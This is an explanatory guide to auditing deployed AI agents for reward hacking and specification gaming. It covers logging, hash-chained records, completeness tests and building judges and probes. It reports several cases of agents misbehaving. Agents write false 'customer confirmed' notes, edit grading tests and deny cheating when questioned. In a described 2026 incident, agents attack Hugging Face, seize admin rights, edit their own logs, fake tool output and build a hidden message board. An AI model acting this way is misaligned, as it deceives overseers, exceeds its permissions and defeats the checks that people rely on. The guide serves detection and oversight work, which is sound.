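# Auditing deployed AI systems for exploited flaws in their objectives, oversight and environment

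## What counts as exploiting a flaw, and what an audit looks at

An AI system can earn a high score, or appear to have done its job, by using a weakness in its instructions, in the software around it or in the checks on its work. Auditors look for this behaviour in a deployed system by going back over the records it left (logs of its actions, files it produced, patterns across many runs) and working out which of its successes were real. The subject grew out of machine learning research, where *specification gaming* usually means behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) restates this definition, which comes from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. A closely related term, *reward hacking*, means earning a high score or reward without doing the task that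 the score should measure.

An *exploit* is an action that satisfies the stated goal or check through a weakness its designers did not intend. In computer security the word means an attack on vulnerable software, but here it also covers actions that involve no break-in. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) splits the idea into two conditions: developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly on whatever function evaluates it. An evaluation catches ordinary failures, which are unintended actions that score badly, but it counts exploits as successes, so auditors have to look for them.

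### Three kinds of flaw

Suppose a company that sells home routers hands its support queue to an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, writes replies and marks each ticket open or closed. The company judges the agent by how many tickets it closes.

A *specification flaw* is a gap between what people want and what the instructions, reward or test require. For example, a company wants its customers to have working routers, but it judges its AI agent by how many tickets it closes. The agent answers every complaint with a link to the manual and closes the ticket at once.

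An *environment flaw* is a weakness that the system can use in the software, permissions or data around it. An administrator mistakenly gives the agent's login access to the billing department's queue as well. The agent closes several hundred billing tickets that nobody assigned to it, which raises its count of closed tickets.

An *oversight flaw* is a weakness in the people, tests or monitors that judge the work. For example, a supervisor checks twenty closed tickets a week but reads only the agent's closing note. The agent writes "customer confirmed the fix" on tickets where the customer never replied.

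All three have well-known counterparts in research. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, most of them new and from the scientists involved. In one, a program learning a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing, and scored on average 20 percent above human players without finishing the race. In another, a person judged through a single camera whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to grasp it.

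These categories overlap. Dharna and colleagues use only two, flawed objectives and flawed environments, and they class the robot hand as a flawed objective because the person's verdict was the reward. A separate category for oversight is more useful after deployment, when the person checking the work often has no part in training. Dharna and colleagues also describe agents in the game StarCraft II that left the area where the researchers' software controlled them, so the game's built-in AI took over and fought their battles. The researchers repaired the boundary, so the case counts as an environment flaw. If the researchers had added a penalty to the reward instead, the paper would have classed it as a flaw in the reward. An auditor can likewise name a flaw after the place where it would be repaired, and list both places if either of two repairs would work.

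### Telling an exploit from its neighbours

Several other things look like exploits on a dashboard of closed tickets. The agent may make an honest error, such as misreading a model number, sending the wrong instructions and closing the ticket in the belief that it has helped. The task may be broken, as when company rules require a refund before closing but the refund tool is down. The agent may take a permitted shortcut, such as closing 300 duplicate complaints with one notice after a regional outage because the support manual allows it. Or a customer may misuse the system by inventing a purchase and talking the agent into a refund. To tell these apart from exploits, an auditor checks what people asked the system to do, what they allowed, what it did and what it reported.

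An audit looks at what people asked the system to do, because some tasks have no honest solution. Researchers build such tasks on purpose. *The Troy Moment* (2026) draws on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks in which no solution can satisfy both the written intent and the tests, so any pass reveals a shortcut. In a live support queue, such contradictions are not deliberate, and the auditor has to find them. A contradiction in the task does not clear the system, though. In a data-entry test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, one of the task files was empty, and the grading code checked only that every task had an answer in roughly the right format. They counted an exploit when the model submitted an answer that passed but did not indicate in it that the task description was missing. An audit should record both the broken task and the exploit in such a run.

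**What people allowed.** Rules are often vaguer than the people who write them think. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) describes Hamin and Edelman's search of old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One CAISI test asks agents to attack a known software vulnerability on a practice server. The old instructions forbade looking up more about the vulnerability, but the evaluators thought it reasonable to download the program's source code, as human researchers do. CAISI rewrote the rule to permit the source code and forbid published analyses and attack code. It found that its improved instructions also reduced false alarms from its review tool. The auditor of the support agent likewise needs the manual as it stood on the day of the 300 closures.

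Opinions differ about what to call the behaviour when no rule forbids it. NIST does not require a broken rule, or that the model understood what the evaluator wanted. That is sensible for measurement, since a solution that defeats the evaluator's intent spoils the result either way. It is a coarse standard for deciding how far to trust a system, because breaking an explicit ban is different from acting where no rule applies. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic used means that ranged from shortcuts and workarounds to actions the rules explicitly prohibited. It seems best to record separately whether the action defeated the task's purpose and whether a rule forbade it.

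**What the system did.** An audit should count attempts and successes separately. CAISI found agents editing the tests that would grade their bug fixes. The edits had no effect because the scoring software restores the tests before grading. Across CAISI's benchmarks, successful cheating was mostly rare, and attempts were much more common. A failed attempt is not an exploit by the definition above, but it is evidence of the same tendency.

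A single run may not be enough to tell an honest error from an exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had models act as customer-service agents and told them to send each customer a rating link at the end of the conversation. Some simulated customers were friendly and some hostile. The researchers measured how much more often a model left out the link with hostile customers than with friendly ones, counting negative differences as zero. A model that omits the link 10 percent of the time with everybody scores zero. One that omits it 30 percent of the time with hostile customers and 10 percent with friendly ones scores 20 points, though any one of those omissions could pass for forgetfulness. Leaving out the link mostly with hostile customers tends to raise the agent's average rating, and errors that consistently help the agent in this way need an explanation beyond forgetfulness.

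The record of actions should also show who initiated the exploit. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) trains a detector on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of runs on command-line tasks. Each run has separate labels for whether it earned its reward, whether the reward came from a hack, and whether the prompt told the agent to hack. Without the last label, misuse by a customer would be counted together with shortcuts the agent found unprompted.

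**What it reported.** An agent that closes a ticket and notes "sent manual link, no reply" has exploited a bad metric openly. If it falsely writes "customer confirmed the fix", it has also misled its supervisor. A false note doesn't prove that the system exploited a flaw, because a system that has made an honest error will often report success too. Asking the system afterwards is of limited help, and its answers also need to be checked against the record. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked models that had tried to cheat about their behaviour, some denied it, and fewer than half of the answers called the behaviour wrong.

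### Audits, tests and live blocking

Testing before release, live blocking and auditing can all use the same detection software, but they work under different conditions. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that an automated search of logs can run during a task or afterwards. Testers before release choose the situations and usually know the right answer, but they cover only the situations they thought of. A live monitor has to stop an action before it takes effect, having seen only part of the run, and every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. An auditor arrives after any harm has happened, but can examine the whole run and its aftermath, such as whether the customer wrote again a week later, and can compare thousands of runs.

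Methods for this later stage are still limited. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), which draws on three workshops and a literature review, reports repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

"Deployed" covers products open to the public, systems inside businesses and government offices, and models that a developer's own staff use to write code or run experiments. Outsiders easily overlook internal use because no customer sees it. Training and test runs are not strictly deployment, but the best-documented investigations of 2026 concern them, including the inquiry into how OpenAI's agents came to attack the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July during a security test.

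One reason to include such runs is that they can affect real people. AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents against real people and organisations. Out-Law News reported that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, so this case also raises the question of what people had allowed.

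Training records are also relevant to how a model behaves in use. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent. These test rates don't predict how often a model will exploit flaws in a support queue, because testers often choose tasks for the opportunities they offer to do so.

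### What the auditor reads

The basic document in an audit is the *transcript*, the record of one run. It contains the instructions, messages, tool calls, tool results and, if saved, the model's reasoning. This reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, is text the model writes before it acts or answers. Dubois and colleagues use the broader word "log", which also includes timestamps, error codes and other data about the run.

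An *artefact* is what a run leaves behind, such as code, files, reports or changed settings. The support agent leaves ticket statuses, closing notes and refunds. Artefacts matter because they can contradict the transcript. For example, the transcript may contain a message promising a refund when the accounts show no refund.

Few organisations can read all of this by hand, so a *judge*, a language model instructed to label transcripts or artefacts, does much of the reading. Keyword searches are cheaper, but when Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using words such as "sorry", they missed models that refused in other terms. Judges also make mistakes. Some start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and some report content that is not there, so Dubois and colleagues advise making the judge cite the passage it relies on.

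### How good is the detector?

Suppose the support agent handles 10,000 tickets, one run each, and 100 of those runs contain an exploit. A judge reads every run and flags some.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent run | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all runs that contain an exploit, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent. *Recall* is the share of runs with an exploit that the search flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of runs without an exploit that the search flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that contain an exploit, here only 80 of 575, or about 14 percent.

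A judge with respectable recall and a low false positive rate has thus produced a pile in which six of every seven runs are innocent. The cause is the low prevalence:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the same judge and a prevalence of 10 percent, precision would be 64 percent. Low prevalence is a realistic assumption. Hamin and Edelman's lower bounds for successful cheating ranged from 0.1 to 4.8 percent of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. The table also shows that the share of flagged runs (5.75 percent) does not measure the share of exploits, and that auditors cannot estimate recall from the flagged runs alone. They also have to check a sample of the other 9,425 runs, which contain the 20 exploits the judge missed.

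Many judges return a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the auditor picks the threshold for flagging a run. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. *AUROC* summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that the judge scores a random exploit higher than a random innocent run. If two exploits score 0.9 and 0.4, and two innocent runs score 0.6 and 0.1, the exploit scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

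A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. Belenky and colleagues quote Terminal-Wrench's results for language-model judges that read 3,632 hacked and 2,352 clean runs. Blanking out the agents' reasoning lowered AUROC only from 0.947 to 0.917, but it lowered recall at a 5 percent false positive rate from 62 to 44 percent. More than half of those runs were hacks, so even a mediocre judge would show high precision on them. If the judge that saw the reasoning were used at the same false positive rate where 0.3 percent of runs contain an exploit, the lower bound Hamin and Edelman found on one security benchmark, about 4 in 100 flagged runs would be real exploits.

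### The order of work

An audit starts with the records and a test of whether they are complete, because the auditor can only search what was kept. The auditor searches them first for known exploits, then for exploits nobody has described yet. When a run looks suspicious, the auditor examines the artefacts it produced to see whether the work is sound. The auditor can estimate how often exploitation happens only after checking cases and getting some idea of what the search missed. Finding out why it happened often takes a *replay*, which means running the same model again from a recorded situation, unchanged or with one thing altered. A serious incident requires all of these steps at once, usually under time pressure, and afterwards a second look at old records that seemed clean. How much of an audit an outsider can believe depends partly on who does the work, what access they have and what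 duty they have to publish. Some questions can't be answered by any review of records.

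## Keeping records that can be audited, and testing whether they are complete

Suppose the router company discovers in May that its support agent closed ticket 512 in March, although the customer's router still doesn't work. An auditor can reconstruct what happened only from what the company chose to store before it suspected a problem. If the only remaining record is "ticket 512 closed, 09:03", the auditor can't tell whether the agent exploited a flaw, made a mistake or used a broken tool.

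### What to record

Two published checklists cover most of what an auditor needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches each kind of record to the causes of harm it can help identify. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report should contain after an attack on an agent, and notes that the same kind of report could be used when the agent itself causes the incident. Neither checklist has a separate entry for the grader, the program or person that scores the work, but an audit for exploits needs one.

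| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and a log of changes to them | Which system acted, and can anyone run it again under the same conditions? |
| Full instructions, including the rules in force that day | What did people ask for, and what did they allow? |
| Every tool call, with its inputs, outputs and errors | What did the system do, and what information did it have at the time? |
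| Reasoning text | What plan did the model write down before it acted? |
| Timestamps and run identifiers | In what order did things happen, and which records belong together? |
| Snapshots of files, memory and permissions, before and after | What could the system reach, and what did it change? |
| Network records | Which other machines did it contact, and do its tool calls account for that? |
| The grader's code and the score | What did the check measure, and did the action raise the score? |
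| Human approvals | Who agreed to the step, and what did they see when they agreed? |
| Identities, and messages between agents | On whose behalf did the system act, and who gave it the task? |

The settings include the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, and the random seed, the number that starts its random choices.

Tool errors are easy to leave out of a log, and they can change the auditor's verdict. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that looks up a customer's order history through a service that limits how many requests it accepts. When the service refuses a request, the agent falls back on generic advice. An auditor who sees only the replies might mistake this for the exploit in which an agent sends everyone a link to the manual. The refusals in the log would point to an overloaded service instead.

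The company should also record what passes through the *scaffolding*, the code that carries text between the model and its tools. A tool may return a full error report, but the scaffolding may show the model only the first lines. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component. They also recommend recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after its use, because the agent's own log may not show it.

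The auditor needs to know what the system could have done as well as what it did. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for the list of available tools and the exact calls. For the agent with mistaken access to the billing queue, the auditor could find the environment flaw in the permission list, then check the calls to see whether the agent used it. For memory, they say a version number is enough for reference material that stays fixed, but the company needs a full copy of anything the agent can write to.

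Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the independence an agent has by design from the independence it actually exercised during the incident. For example, a company may require a supervisor to approve every refund, but in practice the supervisor approves forty at a time. To show this, the approval log has to record the text on the screen and the time of each approval. They also warn that low-level events can be useless to a reader. An entry such as "click at this position" means little unless the log also records that the approve button was there.

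Ezell and colleagues say that reasoning text helps identify nearly every kind of cause, so the company should store it. The auditor should check it against the tool calls, because it doesn't always reflect how the model arrived at its action.

### A record the system cannot reach

A log is weak evidence about a system that can edit it. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents ran in *containers* (closed-off software environments), where they found logs of their own actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that agents commonly edited these logs. The edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a separate mechanism had recorded those.

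The investigators could be less sure of another record, a message board that the agents had improvised inside a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. It copied the board on 20 July, but it says agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the store by 19 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. It considered a material change to the board unlikely but could not rule one out.

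At least one record should therefore come from software that the system has no credentials to change, and go to storage where that software can add entries but not alter old ones. The code that relays tool calls is a natural place for this recorder. The recorder isn't enough on its own, because it stores whatever the agent's machine sends back, and METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made a tool return false output. Logs kept by the systems that the agent's tools act on can help catch this. For example, if the support agent's transcript shows a refund, the payment system should have its own entry for it.

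### Hash-chained logs

People can alter a log too, including staff who are authorized to open it. A *hash-chained log* makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string, here called its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. Each log entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint, which is included in the text used to calculate the entry's own fingerprint.

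Here are three entries for ticket 512. The fingerprints are invented and very short; those of SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Customer reports that router won't connect | none | a41f |
| 2 | 09:02 Agent sends link to manual | a41f | 7c92 |
| 3 | 09:03 Agent closes ticket 512 | 7c92 | e05b |

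Suppose somebody changes entry 2 in April to "Agent talks customer through a reset". When the auditor recalculates its fingerprint, the result is 19d3, but entry 3 still contains 7c92. To hide the change, that person would also have to rewrite entry 3, and its fingerprint would no longer be e05b. If the company sent e05b to an outside party in March, the auditor can compare it with entry 3's current fingerprint and see that the log has changed.

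The match proves that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the three entries since the outside party received e05b. Without that outside copy, the chain proves much less, because anyone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every fingerprint. They could also delete entry 3, which would leave a shorter chain with no visible fault.

Even with the copy, the chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software wrote an entry for every event. If the agent phoned the customer at 09:01 and nothing logged the call, the chain will still pass verification. The chain also can't restore the original text of entry 2, so the company needs a backup too.

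### Testing completeness

To find events that never reached a log, the auditor needs a second record of the same activity. The procedure is as follows.

1. Choose two records that different mechanisms produced and that should contain the same events, such as the mail server's list of sent messages and the agent's transcripts.
2. Fix the period and the kind of event, and draw events at random from one record.
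3. Look for each event in the other record. Note whether you found the exact action, only the run it came from, or nothing.
4. Have a person check the misses and some of the matches. A poor search makes the record look less complete than it is, and false matches make it look more complete.
5. Divide the matches by the sample size and calculate a confidence interval.

The interval shows how far the result could be off because of the luck of the draw. The usual textbook formula works badly for shares close to 100 percent, where it can produce limits above 100. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a matched share p in a sample of n events, its 95 percent limits are

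(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

METR used this kind of test twice in the Hugging Face investigation, sampling messages from the agents' board and searching the transcripts for the writers. About 87 percent of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. A random sample of all entries would have been mostly fragments, so METR sampled only from the other messages.

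METR first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the writers of only 3 of them. A more detailed search by OpenAI found 6. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25 percent, which was probably a slight underestimate because the search missed some writers. The larger sample gave a more precise estimate, with an interval of 20 to 30 percent, compared with 7 to 45 percent for 3 out of 15. Most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts, so OpenAI collected a wider set.

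Once METR had about 1,300 transcripts, it again sampled 100 messages, all from 7 to 13 July. It told an AI agent to search exhaustively for the point where each message was written, and to try other methods if the search failed. The searching agent found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases. In 6 more, it identified only the agent responsible or an agent whose script had sent the message. It could not trace the remaining message to any agent.

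METR had transcripts from the agents that posted 99 of the 100 sampled messages, which gives an interval of 94.6 to 99.8 percent for how well its set covers the agents on the board. To measure whether the transcripts contain everything those agents did, we can use the 93 of 100 messages for which METR found the action itself, which gives an interval of 86 to 97 percent. METR concluded that its agents accounted for "well over 95%" of activity on the board and that it had a bit over 90 percent of the activity itself. Both conclusions are reasonable given the point estimates, though a sample of 100 can't exclude slightly lower values.

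Small samples also limit what a perfect result can establish. If METR had traced all 100 messages, the lower limit of the interval would still have been only 96.3 percent. An auditor who wants a lower limit of 99 percent needs to trace about 380 events without a miss.

A completeness test cannot find gaps in the record it starts from. METR built another dataset by starting from the transcripts and collecting the messages that agents read or wrote in them. METR noted that this method could not have revealed missing transcripts, because a missing transcript adds nothing to the dataset. An auditor who suspects gaps in both records should sample from each in turn. This will still miss events that neither record captured, and some of the agents' communication took place outside the main board, for example through files on an external service. A third record, such as network traffic, may reveal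 that kind of activity.

### The usual gaps, and what can fill them

Some transcripts stop before the run does, and analysts often discard these runs. For example, Dubois and colleagues keep only completed runs in their worked example, which uses the open-source library Inspect Scout to check a security benchmark. That makes sense for comparing scores, but in an audit it could remove the runs that matter, because an exploit can end a run. METR describes agents that apparently crashed their own runs with risky experiments. It's safer to keep incomplete runs in a separate group and report how many there are.

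Outside records can show that a run continued after its transcript ended. For three messages in METR's sample, the likely writer's transcript broke off between half an hour and three and a half hours before the message appeared. The agent was not necessarily still active in every case, because the message with the longest delay came from a background script that may have kept running after the agent finished. In such cases, an auditor can recover the message and its time, but not the reasoning behind it.

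A container reset returns the agent's environment to an earlier state. In the Hugging Face case, it also wiped the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's memory, but messages already on the board survived. One agent remarked in its reasoning on messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. METR estimated that resets had erased the record of 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the board. Its first estimate, 7.5 percent of running time, assumed that all resets were like those whose length it could estimate well. METR then lowered the figure for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so readers can't check that step, although the tracing test suggests a loss of similar size. A company can avoid much of the problem by logging each reset as an event and copying the transcript to outside storage before the reset takes effect.

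The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a web server's reply. If a transcript shows 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 240, the method places step 220 at 14:05. This assumes that every step takes equally long, which is untrue, but the estimates are often good enough.

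METR checked the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the check provides little evidence about accuracy over long stretches without them. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and METR's estimates for those were off by at most a few minutes.

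An auditor can use reconstructed times to tell on which afternoon something happened, but using them to tell which of two agents acted first is risky. METR found one act of tampering that seemed to predate the message board, and suspected a wrong time, a misordered transcript or a mistaken label. Clocks on different machines can also disagree, but if both machines logged the same event, the auditor can measure the difference and correct for it.

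Developers often delete what customers send them. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no content unless the law required it. If the router company had such an agreement, the developer couldn't have helped with ticket 512 in May. Under a 30-day default, the developer would probably have deleted the content by then.

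The company may still have its own copy of the conversation, along with ticket histories, refunds and emails. These records can show what the agent did and often what it told the customer. They don't include the model's reasoning or the exact text it received unless the company logged both. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users for diagnostic information, such as their settings and the permissions they gave the agent. Replaying the conversation may show what the model tends to do in that situation, but it can't establish what happened in March.

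Companies can remedy this by storing records for longer, but that costs money and exposes more personal data. Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that the company extends when an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the six-month minimum in EU law may expire before anyone notices a compromise built up in small steps. An auditor should first stop automatic deletion of records for the runs in question.

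Even when a company's records are complete, privacy limits may prevent the auditor from reading them in full. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company stores from the part it discloses. Ezell and colleagues similarly separate the redacted logs in the incident report from the fuller logs available to investigators who ask.

If the company redacts transcripts by deleting customers' names, the auditor can no longer tell that two conversations a week apart came from the same person. Replacing each customer's name with a unique code, used throughout the records, preserves that link. Codes don't guarantee anonymity, because a customer may mention their address or illness in a message. One compromise is to let a judge search the full text on the company's machines and show the auditor only the passages it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The auditor then needs permission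 to open the full transcript when a passage makes no sense on its own.

Pustozerova and colleagues include login tokens in their checklist because the tokens help to show whose access the agent used, but anyone who steals the log could use them to log in. In most cases the company can store a token's fingerprint instead, which lets the auditor match the token to an account without being able to log in.

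Fingerprints also help when a customer has a right to have their data deleted. Deleting an entry from a hash-chained log would break the chain, so the company can keep the messages in a separate store and put only their fingerprints in the chain. It calculates each fingerprint from the message and a random value, so that nobody can guess a short message from its fingerprint. It can then delete the message and the random value and leave the chain intact. The auditor can still see that a message existed and when it arrived, but not what it said.

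## Searching records for exploits already known

Once the records are reasonably complete, the auditor can search them for exploits already described. The router company might list cases where its agent closes a complaint after sending only the manual link, closes billing tickets that nobody assigned to it, or writes "customer confirmed the fix" when the customer never replied. The list should also include exploits that other people have found. CAISI uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks in which agents repair real past bugs in open-source software. It searched its logs for agents looking up later versions of the code in a project's change history, because other users of the benchmark had reported this.

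Search methods differ greatly in the resources they need. A computer can match text patterns in millions of transcripts with very little computation, while CAISI found it infeasible to have people read every transcript from its tests. Auditors therefore tend to start with the methods that need the fewest resources and save the others for what remains.

### Text patterns and rules

A text search works well when the wording is fixed, as in error messages. It is less reliable for the support agent's notes, where the wording varies. A search for "customer confirmed" returns tickets where the customer really did confirm, and misses the one where the agent wrote "user says all good now".

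A rule that checks tool calls doesn't depend on how the agent worded its messages. The auditor can list every ticket that the agent closed with no customer message after its last reply. That list will include every false confirmation in which the customer stayed silent, along with many tickets that the agent closed properly after a long silence. For the billing tickets, a rule is enough, because the auditor just needs to check whether the agent closed a ticket in a queue that wasn't its own, and a language model would only add errors.

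Rules can also use the outcome of a run. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and at cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Neither pattern proves an exploit, but checking for them is an easy way to choose which runs to read.

Many searches combine rules with a judge. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding model, uses rules to pick out transcripts that may contain reward hacking and a language model to decide which ones do. The language model is told that most candidates are false positives and that its job is to reject those. This saves money and human attention, but the judge can't catch an exploit that the rules missed. If the rules catch 70 percent of exploits and the judge recognises 90 percent of those, the search finds only 63 percent. The rules should therefore be loose.

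### Small classifiers

Between rules and judges there is a cheap method that learns from examples. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. Belenky and colleagues trained an encoder, a small model with 14 million parameters, to turn each Terminal-Wrench transcript into 128 numbers. Training moved the embeddings of any two runs towards a distance set by how many of their three labels (rewarded, hacked, told to hack) differed:

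target distance = 2 × (number of differing labels) / 3

For example, take a run in which an agent was told to hack, did so and earned the reward. It differs in two labels from a run in which an agent was not told to hack and solved the task honestly, so the target distance is 4/3. It differs in one label from a run in which an agent ignored the instruction to hack and earned the reward honestly, so the target distance is 2/3.

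The detector is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the run contains a hack. On 690 transcripts from tasks that the encoder had not seen in training, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83 percent of hacks at a 5 percent false positive rate. A judge built on GPT-5.4 reached 0.951 and 71 percent on the same measures.

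The two results come from different test sets. The judge's set of 442 transcripts left out runs in which an agent was told to hack but earned no reward by hacking, and these runs are hard to tell from hacks. On the same 442 transcripts, the probe scored 0.965 and caught 91 percent, somewhat better than the judge. The probe had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled runs from the same collection, whereas the judge had only a prompt.

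Belenky and colleagues estimate that the probe costs roughly one ten-thousandth as much as the judge. They compare the list price of a judge's call, about one cent, with the cost of the electricity the probe uses, leaving out labelling and training. At that price, judging the support agent's 10,000 tickets would cost about 100 dollars, which the company can probably afford. The company is much less likely to have thousands of labelled exploits to train a probe. A probe makes more sense for a developer with millions of transcripts and many old cases.

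### Building a judge

A judge needs a definition of the exploit, labelled cases to test it on, and several rounds of correction, so setting one up is more like training a new human reviewer than writing a search query.

The search needs a written definition of the exploit, and "Did the agent cheat?" is too vague. For the support agent, the rule might be: "The closing note claims that the customer confirmed the repair, but no customer message confirms it." The rule also needs examples of tickets that count and tickets that don't. A ticket counts if the customer's last message was "I'll try that tonight". It doesn't count if the customer wrote "works now, thanks", or if the agent's note admits that there was no reply.

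In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI describes its own judge, which uses a separate list of known types of cheating for each benchmark. Each list has examples to include and exclude, plus an "other" category. A separate flag marks cheating that led directly to a successful solution. Dubois and colleagues recommend putting everything that affects the verdict into this list of definitions, called the *rubric*, and using the rest of the prompt only for procedure. People who label cases by hand can then work from the same rubric as the judge.

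The judge also needs facts that the transcript may not contain. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI reports that its judges had trouble determining from the transcript whether an agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the score. They also wrongly flagged unfamiliar solutions, and became much more reliable once CAISI also provided the intended solution. The support agent's judge would similarly need the company's manual and the ticket's final status.

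Dubois and colleagues advise asking for the explanation before the verdict, which makes the verdict easier to check. Judges also tend to overlook things in the middle of long transcripts, so dividing the text can help. METR cuts transcripts into pieces and repeats the first five messages with each piece, so that the judge always has the task description. But a judge that sees one piece at a time may miss problems when the evidence is spread out, for example when a customer's complaint on page 2 contradicts the agent's claim of success on page 40.

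**Collecting labelled cases.** CAISI began with "overzealous" judges, which it asked to flag, for example, any use of internet search or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then sorted and labelled the results, and CAISI stored the labels for later tests. False alarms at this stage take some time to read, but an exploit that no judge flags may never be discovered.

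When real exploits are scarce, auditors can add artificial ones. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) presents TRACE, a collection of 517 transcripts, 249 of them benign. Three software engineers checked the generated transcripts and accepted about 81 percent, rejecting more in the categories that depend on judgement. HackBench, a test set in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), mixes natural and artificial hacks from agents doing machine learning research. It labels individual commands, so it can also test whether a judge identifies the right step.

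The people who label should not see the judge's verdicts. One careful person is enough to label factual matters, such as whether a customer replied, but several people should label matters of judgement, such as whether an answer was a serious attempt to help. The sample should also include runs that the judge did not flag.

**Test on held-out cases.** The auditor should set aside some labelled cases and not look at them while writing the rubric. Dubois and colleagues tested a judge for refusals on 400 samples. It reached an *F1 score* of 0.998 for whether the agent refused at all and sorted 99 percent of samples correctly into four categories. F1 combines precision and recall:

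F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both of the measures it combines are high. A judge of exploits is unlikely to score as high as this judge of refusals, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and one researcher could label them. The paper names GPT-5 as the model behind the judge in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it's unclear which model produced the score.

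While checking the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the judge again on the same validation set. The change was sensible, but the second run was not an independent test because they had used those cases to improve the rubric. An auditor who expects several rounds of revision should reserve a second validation set for the final test.

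Disagreement between judges is useful as well. CAISI ran several models on the same transcripts and looked for unclear rules where they differed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) shows. It places optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and has two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decide whether agents took them. The judges agreed on 93.6 percent of runs, with a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.872. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

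kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.872 implies chance agreement of about 50 percent here. On one group of tasks, where the data contained no real signal to learn, the judges agreed on 86.4 percent of runs, but kappa was only 0.52. Most of those runs evidently got the same label, so two judges would often agree by chance. The real disagreements came from different views of how much random noise to tolerate, which the rubric didn't settle.

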